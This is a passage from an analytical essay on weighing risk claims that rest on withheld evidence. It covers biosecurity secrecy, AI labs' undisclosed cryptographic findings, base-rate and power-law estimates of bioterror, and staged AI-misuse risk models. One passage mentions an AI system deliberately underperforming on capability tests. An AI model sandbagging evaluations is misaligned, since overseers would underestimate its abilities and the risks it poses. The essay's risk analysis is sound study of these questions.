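People may also give a claim too much weight because it is secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on how Americans judge foreign policy information. In one, participants making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave more weight to secret information than to public information.

Another experiment used two real government papers from 1995 about whether the United States should stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. The State Department's paper favoured intervening and the National Security Council's opposed it. The researchers, quoted in Schneier's *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, say they chose at random which paper to describe as formerly classified. Most participants thought the paper with that description was more accurate and better reasoned. Because the choice was random,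 a real difference in the papers' quality can't explain the result.

Officials may be more persuasive when they are unnamed. *Unnamed but Reassuring* reports two survey experiments, on nationally representative samples, in which messages from unnamed officials raised support for covert action more than messages from named officials did. The effect came from what participants inferred about the operation's chance of success and did not depend on their politics.

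These experiments studied the general public's judgments about foreign policy, so they don't establish whether professional risk analysts make the same mistake, or how large it would be. Giving secret information some extra credit can be reasonable, since governments spend a lot of money collecting facts that nobody else has. But officials classify a document because its release could do damage, which can be true even if the document is wrong. In the earlier example, an analyst who doubled the likelihood ratio from 3 to 6 because the evidence was labeled secret would end up at 40% instead of 25% without having learned anything more about the model.

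### The dispute over secrecy in biosecurity

Biosecurity specialists often ask others to accept conclusions without the details behind them, and critics inside and outside the field think they ask too much. The philosopher David Thorstad, who also disputes some of the published numbers, complains that he could not get a clear statement of the threat. Without one, an analyst has no hypothesis to evaluate.

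Other critics, who focus on policy, argue that an organisation seeking new laws on the strength of secret information should meet a higher standard than usual in its reasoning, evidence and funding. They say it should set out its whole model of the risk, specify in advance what would count as evidence against that model, and pay capable people who disagree to examine the secret information. In the formula, these steps all lower the chance that the organisation would make the claim if it were false, and none requires publishing anything dangerous.

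Some critics share the biosecurity community's goals. Senior specialists disagree about what counts as an information hazard, and they can't easily explain to a newcomer why a topic is off limits without discussing it. Junior people therefore tend to adopt their seniors' conclusions without learning the reasons, and concentrate on a short list of approved projects. When ten of them agree that a threat is serious, an outsider may be hearing the opinion of one or two people.

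Secrecy can also make it hard to justify spending. At $500 each, high-end respirators for 1% of the world's population, or 80 million people, would cost $40 billion, and they last only about five years. A finance ministry would reasonably want to know why cheaper masks wouldn't be enough, and part of the answer depends on features of the threat that advocates don't want to describe.

Defenders of secrecy reply that governments routinely base laws on evidence the public can't see, for example about spying or nuclear weapons. Critics point out that the secret evidence for Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction turned out to be wrong. Both points are fair, but neither settles how much to believe a particular biosecurity organisation.

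Often only a small part of an argument depends on withheld evidence. For example, the case for making developers liable for misuse of models that anyone can download has four premises: models without safeguards can already help attackers significantly, or soon will; companies can train a model to refuse harmful requests; users can strip this training out of a downloaded model; and liability would push companies to estimate the danger before release. Only the first premise rests on hazardous material. An outsider can assess the other three in the normal way, treat the first as testimony, and ask for safer tests that bear on it.

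Bakerlee and Alexanian defend caution but agree that it is "awful" for the quality of thinking in the field, since it limits coordination and innovative ideas and leaves new people confused. They wager, though, that decisions about priorities rarely depend on the mechanism of a speculative future threat. A discussion group can assume a fatality rate and speed of spread for a virus, and compare most defences without specifying its biology. This works well for deciding what to do if such a virus appeared, but it is much less useful for estimating how likely someone is to make one, because that depends on the biology.

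They also point out that if twenty-four people discover a hazard and keep quiet, a twenty-fifth can still disclose it, and that can't be undone, so they advise consulting others before acting. Their guidance is for newcomers in reading groups, and they accept that the balance changes for someone who could use the information to reduce the risk.

Their example of the weapon design that others would rediscover in ten years seems to contain a mistake. They suppose that the design accounts for 5% of catastrophic biological risk over the thirty-year period, and conclude that raising its contribution by half could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk. But half of its contribution is 2.5% of the total risk, which is less than 2.5 percentage points. If the total risk is 4%, publication raises it to 4.1%, whereas their wording implies 6.5%. The two increases are equal only if the total risk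 is 100%, or if they meant the original 5% as an absolute probability, which isn't how they describe it.

A careless conversation that raised the chance of global catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point would still be terrible, so their advice may well be right. But the mistake makes the added risk look 25 times as large as it is in this example, and readers can catch it only because the calculation is public. Outsiders should assume that hidden estimates contain such mistakes at least as often, since fewer people check them.

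### Undisclosed weaknesses in cryptography

In late 2026 the same problem arose over the cryptography that protects the internet. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain AI companies were withholding major cryptographic discoveries. Rumours spread for days, and Mowshowitz thinks much of the early talk came from people misreading Aaronson. If so, hundreds of posts added no evidence beyond one expert's inference.

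On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which protects data using problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Claude had found a theoretical attack for quantum computers, but at the key sizes people use, it was far slower than existing attacks. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, agreed that it fell far short of breaking current standards. Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?* concluded that the rumours had apparently started with this result and that nothing had changed for real-world security. Others criticised Anthropic for causing a panic by keeping something harmless secret for weeks.

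The harmless result reasonably explained the rumours, but it did not rule out a second secret. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had "separately found weaknesses" in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government and would not publish their methods or exact timelines. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers.

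The statement contains several claims, and they deserve different amounts of trust. The most basic is that a significant weakness exists, and Anthropic has a relevant track record on claims of this kind. In July 2026 it published an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. The attack cut the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's developers had every reason to defend the scheme, but they accepted the result and withdrew HAWK from the US standards process the next day, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*.

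Some cryptographic claims are much easier to verify than others. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), from the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, explains that anyone can check a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. A subtle speed-up is harder to verify because, even if a computer checks a formal proof of it, experts still have to make sure that the theorem expresses the right thing. The December weaknesses may be closer to the harder kind. According to a Turkish news article, *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, Axios reported that the companies could not yet break current encryption but might be close to doing so with enough computing power. An outsider should therefore allow for some honest error.

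"Separately" is the most valuable word in the statement, because it suggests that neither company was just repeating the other. The missing timelines would help to confirm this. Even a company that searched because it had heard of the other's success would have found nothing if no weakness existed, unless it made the same mistake. The companies don't specify whether they found the same weakness or different ones.

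The NSA learned of the discoveries from the companies, but it employs cryptographers who can look for errors, so its alarm adds some evidence that the claim is true. The response from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, adds almost none. In *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*, Mozilla acknowledged that nobody had told it the nature of the discoveries, then assumed that a well-resourced state might now be able to break at least one widely used system. Stating that assumption openly and changing its plans accordingly was a sensible way to act on withheld evidence, but an analyst who treated the decision as further confirmation would be counting the companies' claim twice.

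Suppose, using invented numbers, that the analyst starts at 10% and gives the first company's claim a likelihood ratio of 10, given the record in July. This raises belief to 53%. The second company gets a ratio of 4 because it may not be fully independent, which raises belief to 82%. A ratio of 3 for the NSA raises it to 93%, and Mozilla's ratio of 1 leaves it there. Treating the two companies and the NSA as fully independent, each with a ratio of 10, would give 99%. That would leave less than 1% doubt instead of 7%, a difference that matters to anyone deciding whether to spend a large sum replacing equipment.

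The companies' actions also support the claim. They brought the migration of their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, a needless expense and disruption if the weakness isn't real. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) notes that joint communications from the two are rare, but agreement between these rivals is weaker evidence than it first appears because both gain when people believe that AI is powerful. Anthropic had also just sold shares to the public for the first time, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* mentions.

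The companies' second claim, that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public", is weaker evidence than it sounds. The NSA and two other US agencies similarly denied "an immediate and widespread threat". Mozilla noticed that this wording doesn't rule out an immediate threat to a few high-value targets. Officials would probably have issued the same reassurance whether or not such a threat existed, so it is little evidence either way, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

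The companies also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. By then the NSA had reportedly asked them to suspend their cryptography research, so they had an obvious interest in this conclusion. An outsider can judge the argument without seeing the hidden mathematics. A reader who believes the companies about the weakness has no reason to trust them equally on how they should be regulated.

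Outsiders also tried to infer what the companies were withholding. Xataka's *Casi todo Internet ya cifra para la era cuántica* reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda studied which methods the NSA wanted agencies to mark as unapproved. The list included the signature method EdDSA and 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA, an older, very common system. Valsorda inferred that those curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, and that the attack ran on ordinary computers.

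Another specialist, Ryan Hurst, replied that the NSA had already left one of those curves, P-256, off its approved list in 2015, and nobody ever confirmed an attack on it. The agency might well have listed that curve again with or without a new discovery, so its presence is poor evidence of one. Hurst's explanation doesn't account for EdDSA, so Valsorda's inference depends mostly on that entry. The episode also shows that even a list of precautions can reveal part of the secret, which is a problem for anyone who withholds evidence.

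Two members of Congress had asked for a classified briefing from both companies and several agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Most lawmakers would know little about cryptography, so the briefing's value would depend on whether independent cryptographers were there to ask questions. The Cryptography Incident Review Group urged AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. That would be more useful to outsiders, because without it, the absence of RSA from the NSA's list could mean that strong models attacked it for months and failed, or that nobody has tried very hard yet.

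## Estimates from the historical record

An outside analyst can also start by counting past attacks, which are mostly public knowledge, without seeing hazardous material. The count gives a base rate, which is how often a given kind of event has happened, and the analyst can adjust it for whatever else they learn. This is difficult for very deadly biological attacks because the count is zero.

### Estimating from zero

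No deliberate biological attack has killed at least 100,000 people in the roughly 80 years since the Second World War. Under the statistical rule of three, if an event hasn't happened in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*, which here is 3.75% a year. At that rate, the chance of 80 years without such an attack would be only about 5%, and at higher rates it would be even lower. The record is also consistent with much lower rates, such as one in a million a year, so the upper bound is not a best estimate.

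For a single figure, analysts often use the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced while working out how confident to be that the sun will rise tomorrow:

annual probability ≈ (events + 1) ÷ (years + 2)

For a record of 80 years with no attacks, Laplace's rule of succession gives an annual probability of 1/82, or about 1.2%. The formula adds two imaginary years to the record, one with an attack and one without. When the real count is zero, the estimate depends heavily on that imaginary attack. Some statisticians add half an event and half a non-event instead, which lowers the estimate to 0.6%.

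Both rules also depend on which years the analyst includes and what counts as an event.

| Record | Years | Events | 95% upper bound, per year | Laplace's rule, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 1945 | 80 | 0 | 3.75% | 1.2% |
| Since the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 | 50 | 0 | 6% | 1.9% |
| Since capable chatbots appeared in late 2022 | 4 | 0 | 53% | 17% |
| Since 1945, counting the 1977 influenza | 80 | 1 | 5.8% | 2.4% |

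The rule of three is inaccurate for very short records, so the 53% comes from the exact formula. A shorter period gives a higher estimate because it contains less evidence, not because those years were more dangerous.

The 1977 influenza is the hardest case to classify. A type of flu that had vanished in 1957 reappeared in China and the Soviet Union, mostly infecting people too young to have been exposed to it before. According to *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences*, the virus was almost genetically identical to strains from 1950, and the most likely explanation is a laboratory accident or an escape from a vaccine trial. Pielke, in *The Original Pandemic Lab Leak Debate*, puts the deaths at about 700,000, though *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* notes that estimates vary widely.

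An estimate of deliberate attacks should leave out accidents. However, *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain of Function Debate* (2015) also considers a third possible origin, deliberate release as a weapon. An analyst who gave this a 5% chance would count it as 0.05 of an event, which raises Laplace's figure only from 1.2% to 1.3%. The outbreak is more informative about severity. If people did release the virus, the outbreak shows that releasing even a fairly mild virus can kill hundreds of thousands once it spreads, whatever the intent.

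The more serious problem with both rules is that each gives the same probability to every kind of event that has never happened. An attack that kills 100,000 people and one that kills everyone are both estimated at 1.2% a year. Laplace's rule also implies about a 50% chance of at least one such event in the next 80 years, which is arguable for an attack that kills 100,000 people but absurd for extinction. To give them different probabilities, an analyst needs information about how frequency falls as attacks get larger.

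### What smaller attacks add

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) takes its counts from a risk assessment commissioned by the US government. The assessment lists 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 and 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015, or about one of each per year. Many of these were hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody, which is probably why Batalis counts so few attacks in all of history. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents, only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone.

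States have done more damage. Histories covering 1915 to 2000 record 18 uses or possible uses of biological weapons, about one every five years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie halve this rate to 10% a year because many of the cases occurred during great-power wars, which are infrequent. For the worst state attacks, they assume a 1% annual chance and a toll of thousands to tens of thousands of deaths. The evidence for that toll is limited to one Japanese attack in wartime China that led to an estimated 30,000 deaths and one epidemic, possibly unnatural, with more than 17,000 cases. The second figure overstates the toll because it includes people who survived.

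The Japanese attack also shows how much the threshold matters. It killed fewer than 100,000 people, but it would meet Righetti's threshold of 10,000 if Righetti's definition included states. Japan's whole campaign might meet even the 100,000 threshold if it were counted as one event rather than town by town.

### Three routes to an extinction estimate

Millett and Snyder-Beattie wanted to compare the cost of preventing human extinction with the cost of ordinary biosecurity, so they needed a probability for extinction, an event far outside the historical record. They estimated it using three methods, one of them in two versions.

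| Method | Inputs | Annual chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford | Median answer of 2% by 2100 for an engineered pandemic | About 200 in a million |
| Research on potential pandemic viruses | 0.016% to 0.8% annual chance of a pandemic; 1 in 10,000 such pandemics ends in extinction | 0.016 to 0.8 in a million |
| Power law for terrorism | One attack a year; exponent 0.5; 10% of attacks that kill over 5 billion end in extinction | 1.4 in a million |
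| Power law for war | One war every two years; exponent 0.41; 10% of the worst wars are biological; 10% of those end in extinction | 0.5 in a million |

The highest figure is more than 10,000 times the lowest. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the survey answers "likely highly subjective and unreliable". The other three rows each contain a guess about how often a vast catastrophe leads to extinction, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie admit that the 1 in 10,000 in the second row is "somewhat arbitrary".

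An analyst interested in catastrophic misuse can stop before that guess. The second method starts from an estimate that accidents in US laboratories have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of starting a global pandemic each year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this to include deliberate misuse, which the government's assessment judged about as serious as accidents, and multiply by four because they assume only a quarter of the research happens in the United States. The result is the 0.016% to 0.8% in the table, half of which, 0.008% to 0.4%, is for deliberate release. The assessment put the deaths from an escaped flu virus at 4 million to 80 million, so these estimates are for events far above the 100,000 threshold, with no assumption about extinction.

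### Stretching a power law

In a power law, multiplying the size of an event by some factor always divides its frequency by the same amount, wherever on the scale one starts. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's version for terrorism is:

chance that an attack kills at least *x* people = *x*^(−0.5)

An attack ten times as deadly is therefore about three times as rare, and one a hundred times as deadly is ten times as rare. About one attack in 316 would kill at least 100,000 people, and one in 70,000 would kill at least 5 billion. At one attack a year, the annual chances are 0.3% and 0.0014%. The chance of extinction is taken to be a tenth of the second figure, which makes extinction over 2,000 times less likely than an attack that kills at least 100,000.

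With an exponent this small, most of the expected deaths come from the rarest and largest events. Attacks that large probably haven't happened yet, so the average death toll of past attacks will usually be too low an estimate.

The exponent comes from *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007), which fitted power laws to thousands of attacks since 1968. Only 19 of those attacks used chemical or biological weapons. The nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway accounts for 5,012 of the roughly 5,200 casualties in that group, and Clauset and colleagues call the Tokyo figure "erroneously high". These casualties include injuries, whereas Millett and Snyder-Beattie apply the exponent to deaths, and the Tokyo attack killed 14 people. Because the attack was chemical, it also provides no evidence about how a contagious disease would spread.

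The exponent is very uncertain because the data include so few attacks. Its standard error is 0.2, so values of 0.3 and 0.7 are both quite plausible. An exponent of 0.3 gives a 3.2% annual chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people, while 0.7 gives 0.03%. For extinction, the two estimates differ by a factor of about 7,500, because 5 billion deaths is much further from the data.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that when a risk estimate is extremely low, greater uncertainty usually means greater risk. For example, giving equal weight to exponents of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 produces an average risk of 1.2% a year for 100,000 deaths, four times the estimate from 0.5 alone, because the low exponent raises the average much more than the high one reduces it.

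The other input, one attack a year, is probably too high because it includes hoaxes and failures, whereas in the formula every attack kills at least one person. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, an article based on interviews with biosecurity professionals, counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s. At one fatal attack in forty years, the 0.3% falls to about 0.008%.

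Many natural phenomena follow a power law over a wide range and then depart from it because of some physical limit. An estimate for 100,000 deaths extrapolates to about 20 times the largest casualty figure in the chemical and biological data, and one for 5 billion extrapolates to a million times that figure. The estimate for 100,000 is a rough guess with some basis in the record, but it's hard to see the one for 5 billion as more than an illustration.

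### One in thirty

The best-known estimate in this field comes from *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100 at 1 in 30, against 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. Ord's estimate covers permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, and isn't limited to pandemics caused by terrorists. Spread over about 80 years, 1 in 30 is roughly 0.04% a year, or 300 times the power-law figure for extinction by terrorism.

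Any existential catastrophe of this kind would kill far more than 100,000 people, so someone who accepts Ord's figure must put the annual chance of passing that lower threshold above 0.04%. Accepting the power law's 0.3% as well would mean believing that about one in seven attacks on that scale ends civilisation for good, which seems much too high. Anyone who agrees with Ord should therefore probably expect many more large attacks than the power law predicts.

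In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) finds no argument in Ord's evidence that leads to his estimate of 1 in 30. Ord lists laboratory escapes, but a US government assessment of such laboratory research modelled at most 80 million deaths and did not mention existential risk. Ord describes the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which had 9,000 scientists, but leaves out an expert's view that it never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle. Ord also suggests that states might build a doomsday disease as a deterrent, and Thorstad replies that they already have nuclear weapons for deterrence.

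Ord and Thorstad also disagree about motives. Ord cites Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo attack, as a group that wanted to destroy humanity, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie say the same. Thorstad says the research record shows this is false, and that a motive would not establish that anyone will have the means. Thorstad also finds little credible support for Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power-law estimates, and points out that even the most favourable published one is orders of magnitude below Ord's.

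Replying to the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Steven Byrnes argued that do-it-yourself biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than today's, and that nobody can have empirical evidence about 2085 yet. Vasco Grilo, who had shared the post, answered that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too, and that analysts can still extrapolate from trends, such as how laboratory accidents have changed as sequencing became cheaper. Another commenter, Larks, noted that the Soviets presumably kept the most dangerous parts of their programme the most secret, which is a reason to be cautious about public histories in general.

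Thorstad's claim that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's figure held up worst. One commenter said that the support for it in an earlier post came from two papers, with seven authors in total, and a panel of four. Another, JWS, cited a forecasting tournament in which specialists put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1%, a third of Ord's figure. That difference does not suggest deep scepticism, although many of those specialists, like Ord, had links to the effective altruism movement.

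A commenter called calebp complained that Thorstad calls Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 too high without offering another. Thorstad is right that the estimate has no visible derivation, but this doesn't make any particular lower number correct. The historical record is not enough to settle the question either. If Ord's annual rate had applied since 1945, there would still have been about a 97% chance of no catastrophe so far, and survivors would see a history without an extinction whatever the risk had been.

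*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) gives another reason to be wary of the highest published figures, the optimizer's curse. When people estimate many risks with random error and then focus on the highest estimates, those estimates tend to be too high, especially where uncertainty is large. Engineered pandemics are near the top of many such lists, and estimates of their risk are highly uncertain.

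### Why there have been so few attacks

How far to project the past rarity of biological attacks into the future depends partly on why they have been rare. Olvera's interviewees say biological weapons are hard to make, partly because the work takes tacit knowledge, and are also bad weapons. An attacker can't time or aim a disease, and can't vaccinate their own side without giving the plan away. Most people who want to cause harm choose the tool most likely to achieve their goal, and a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable.

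Few people have both the necessary skill and access. Olvera asked two specialists how many Americans could misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities, and perhaps up to three times as many with industry included. Michael Montague estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how difficult one technical step is and whether colleagues would notice someone using a laboratory at night. Montague multiplied several small fractions as if they were independent, but skilled people tend to work in well-equipped laboratories, so the true number is probably higher than his method suggests.

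Motive may matter more than either. Transformer reports that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the 2001 anthrax letters remain the country's deadliest biological attack. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism. Those who do rarely have the expertise and resources, according to the article.

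The most convincing explanation of the historical record is that biological weapons are bad weapons. This accounts for the behaviour of attackers with ordinary political or military aims, but it works much less well for someone who wants to kill as many people as possible, because an uncontrollable disease would suit that aim. Such people are very rare, but they are a large part of the concern about catastrophic misuse.

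### If AI changes the process

All of these estimates assume that the future will resemble the period that produced the record. Millett and Snyder-Beattie concede that their historical models "fail to account for the primary source of future risk", which is technology that lets many more people build advanced weapons. Amodei worries that AI gives intelligence to people who are malicious but otherwise average. If attacks have been rare because few people have both malice and skill, AI could remove the reason the count has stayed at zero. The few years since capable chatbots appeared are too short a record to rule this out, as the 53% upper bound shows.

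On the other hand, the internet and cheaper laboratory tools also spread knowledge, and the quiet decades include both. Clauset and colleagues found that the frequency of the most severe terrorist attacks barely changed between 1977 and 2006, despite the fall of communism and much new technology. But those were mostly bombings and shootings, so this is weak evidence about biological attacks. Olvera thinks AI hasn't yet changed the attacker's calculation much, because it makes bombs and cyberattacks easier too, but says that automated laboratories could change it.

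One way to allow for AI is to multiply a historical rate. In Righetti's model, AI makes a lone attacker or very small group about seven times as likely to start an epidemic in a given year. Multiplying the estimates for 100,000 deaths by seven raises Laplace's from 1.2% to about 8.5%, the power law's from 0.3% to about 2%, and the version based on fatal attacks from 0.008% to about 0.06%. The factor of seven is uncertain and shouldn't apply to states, whose scientists need the help less. Even so, the choice of baseline affects the answer far more than the adjustment for AI does, because the highest baseline is about 150 times the lowest.

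The record may be more useful as a warning system. If AI mainly increases the number of attackers, small and failed attacks should increase first, since they are by far the most common. A rise from one incident a year to seven would be obvious within a year or two if governments disclosed the incidents. But if AI mainly helps already capable people carry out deadlier attacks, the number of attacks might stay the same while the exponent falls. A drop from 0.5 to 0.4 would triple the chance that an attack kills 100,000 people, and governments could not detect that change by counting small incidents.

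## Estimates built from the stages of an attack

An analyst can estimate the chance of an attack that has never happened by splitting it into stages and judging how hard each one is. In a risk model of this kind, the chance that an attempt succeeds is:

P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stages 1 and 2) × …

Each factor is the chance of completing a stage for someone who has already completed all the earlier ones. The analyst needs to know how difficult each stage is, but not what it involves. For example, a specialist who has seen hazardous material can estimate that about one serious group in five would complete the second stage, and need not reveal what that stage is.

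Bakerlee and Alexanian similarly treat the weapon itself as a black box. They let discussion groups use an imaginary respiratory virus, "SARS-CoV-X", and leave its biology unspecified. The virus might kill 99% of the people it infects, spread as easily as measles, resist every current vaccine, or pass between people for six months before symptoms appear.

The black box supplies the last factor in a risk model, the harm that a successful attack would do. The analyst still needs a probability for each stage, but can try every plausible value for one that is unknown. If a government would buy the same protective equipment whether a hidden stage has a 1% or a 20% chance of success, it can decide without the secret detail. If the decision would change within that range, the analyst at least knows which number to request from someone with access.

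Righetti does something like this for the 20% chance that an attack "takes off" into an epidemic. He bases it largely on private conversations with experts, and offers further details only to some decision-makers. But he publishes the three component probabilities behind it: 40%, 50% and 80%. Their product is 16%, so an outsider can see that he rounded up, even if they can't judge the three numbers. Righetti also discloses that experts' and forecasters' survey answers to the main technical question clustered around two very different values, so an average would represent almost nobody's opinion.

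### A worked example

Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that people make five serious attempts a year. Each attempt has to pass three stages, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, and a success has a 0.1 chance of being catastrophic:

5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or 0.05% a year

If AI doubles the chance of passing each of the first two stages, the annual risk quadruples to 0.2%. Even if AI made success at the first two stages certain, 19 in 20 attempts would still fail at the third, and the annual risk would be 2.5%. Someone who is confident that AI can't help with the third stage, and that the number of attempts will stay at five, can therefore rule out a higher risk without knowing what any of the stages are.

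Errors in the probabilities multiply too. Suppose the number of attempts is known to be five, but each of the four probabilities could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, some will probably cancel, and the exponent grows only with the square root of the number of probabilities. The result is then uncertain by a factor of about 3^√4, or 9, so the estimate of 0.05% becomes a range from about 0.006% to 0.45%. If all four errors are in the same direction, none cancel, and the factor is 3⁴, or 81. The range is then 0.0006% to 4%.

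Errors in the stage probabilities tend to be in the same direction when they have a common cause. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give the example of tests that miss some of what an AI system can do, perhaps because the system deliberately underperforms. Every stage probability that relies on those tests will then be too low.

Uncertainty grew in the same way for Righetti's reviewers. Their typical range spanned about a factor of 10 for the number of people capable of an attack, a factor of 100 for the annual chance of an epidemic, and a factor of 1,000 for expected deaths.

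### From a test score to a risk estimate

SaferAI, the nonprofit that rates companies' safety policies, has published the most detailed method for building these models. The method has six steps, which Murray and colleagues developed using cyberattacks because the data on them are better.

They first choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their categories allow 560 combinations, so they discard unrealistic ones, such as a hobbyist breaking into a well-guarded defence network, and favour those with a historical record. For cyber, this leaves nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states.

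Modellers then break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of passing each stage, and the damage from a success. How finely to divide the stages is a matter of judgement. Narrower stages are easier to estimate and to match with a test of AI ability. But each further split commits the modellers to particular routes, and they will miss some that an expert judging the broader stage would have allowed for. Experts may also picture different attacks when judging neighbouring stages, so the combined estimate may not describe an attack that any of them had in mind.

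The modellers then estimate the risk without AI, using incident reports, case studies and expert review. As a check, they sent a reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three, which is reassuring, although this was one person working in a field with plenty of incident data.

To account for AI, the method needs an indicator of what a system can do. SaferAI uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and ranks the tasks by difficulty. For cyber risk, it uses Cybench, which consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which is based on real software flaws.

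In the fifth step, experts estimate the uplift. For each stage, SaferAI asks them to imagine that a particular task is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve, and to estimate an attacker's chance of passing the stage with full access to that system. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve that links benchmark performance to the chance of success. The experts do the same for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. They answer individually, discuss their answers and revise them. A single scenario can require 50 estimates from each expert. To reduce the number, SaferAI skips any stage that attackers already pass at least 85% of the time, since AI can add little there.

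This step is especially useful to outsiders because, once the curves exist, anyone can use them to turn a new system's benchmark results into a risk estimate.

Finally, a computer combines the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, it picks one expert, randomly draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Many runs produce a range of possible totals, which supports statements such as "there is a 10% chance that annual damage exceeds $1 billion". Because each run uses a single expert's answers, an expert who is pessimistic about every stage produces pessimistic totals. Simply multiplying everyone's most likely values would give neither the most likely total nor the average one.

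### What the cyber models found

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI and its collaborators applied the method to all nine scenarios. They assumed that attackers could get around any safeguards, and did not model how defenders might respond. With the best AI of October 2025, expected annual damage was above the no-AI baseline in seven scenarios, and it was higher still with a hypothetical system that could solve every benchmark task. Amateur phishing had the largest increase from existing AI. Otherwise, neither unskilled nor skilled attackers consistently gained more, and no single factor explained most of the increase.

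Estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by top-tier states. This was partly because of a judgement that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. The rest of the fall seems to be an artefact of the ranges in the estimates with AI, which were narrower and more symmetrical than in the baseline. They left out some of the rare, very expensive outcomes, which lowered the average. The fall is therefore poor evidence that AI made these attacks less damaging.

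SaferAI advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers, which are also out of date. Its "state of the art" case assumed a system that solved 55% of Cybench. By July 2026 the best result was about 93%, according to Anterola and colleagues, who rejected the benchmark as an indicator for that reason. At that level, Cybench can measure little further progress. For the factors that depend on it, the case in which AI solves every task is now closer to reality than the "state of the art" case.

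### Language models as experts

Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts with different backgrounds, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

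SaferAI compared the two groups on the scenario they had both estimated. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were each estimated 70% too low, the true total would be about 37 times the estimate, even if every stage probability were right. The actual gap was smaller, but the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts'. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. SaferAI thinks all its results for total risk may be too low.

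The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this is weak support for their answers because all five were the same model. They also sometimes predicted less uplift from a system that could solve a harder task, which makes no sense if it can also solve the easier ones. The humans made mistakes too. One gave an estimate that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently by overlooking the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. But the humans, unlike the simulated experts, became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which seems right for systems nobody has seen.

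*Scalable Delphi* (2026) is more optimistic, reporting that language models in a structured procedure produced calibrated judgements that agreed with those of human experts, in minutes instead of months. The speed matters because AI systems can change substantially before a human panel finishes one scenario. But a simulated panel that agrees with the human experts will be wrong whenever they are.

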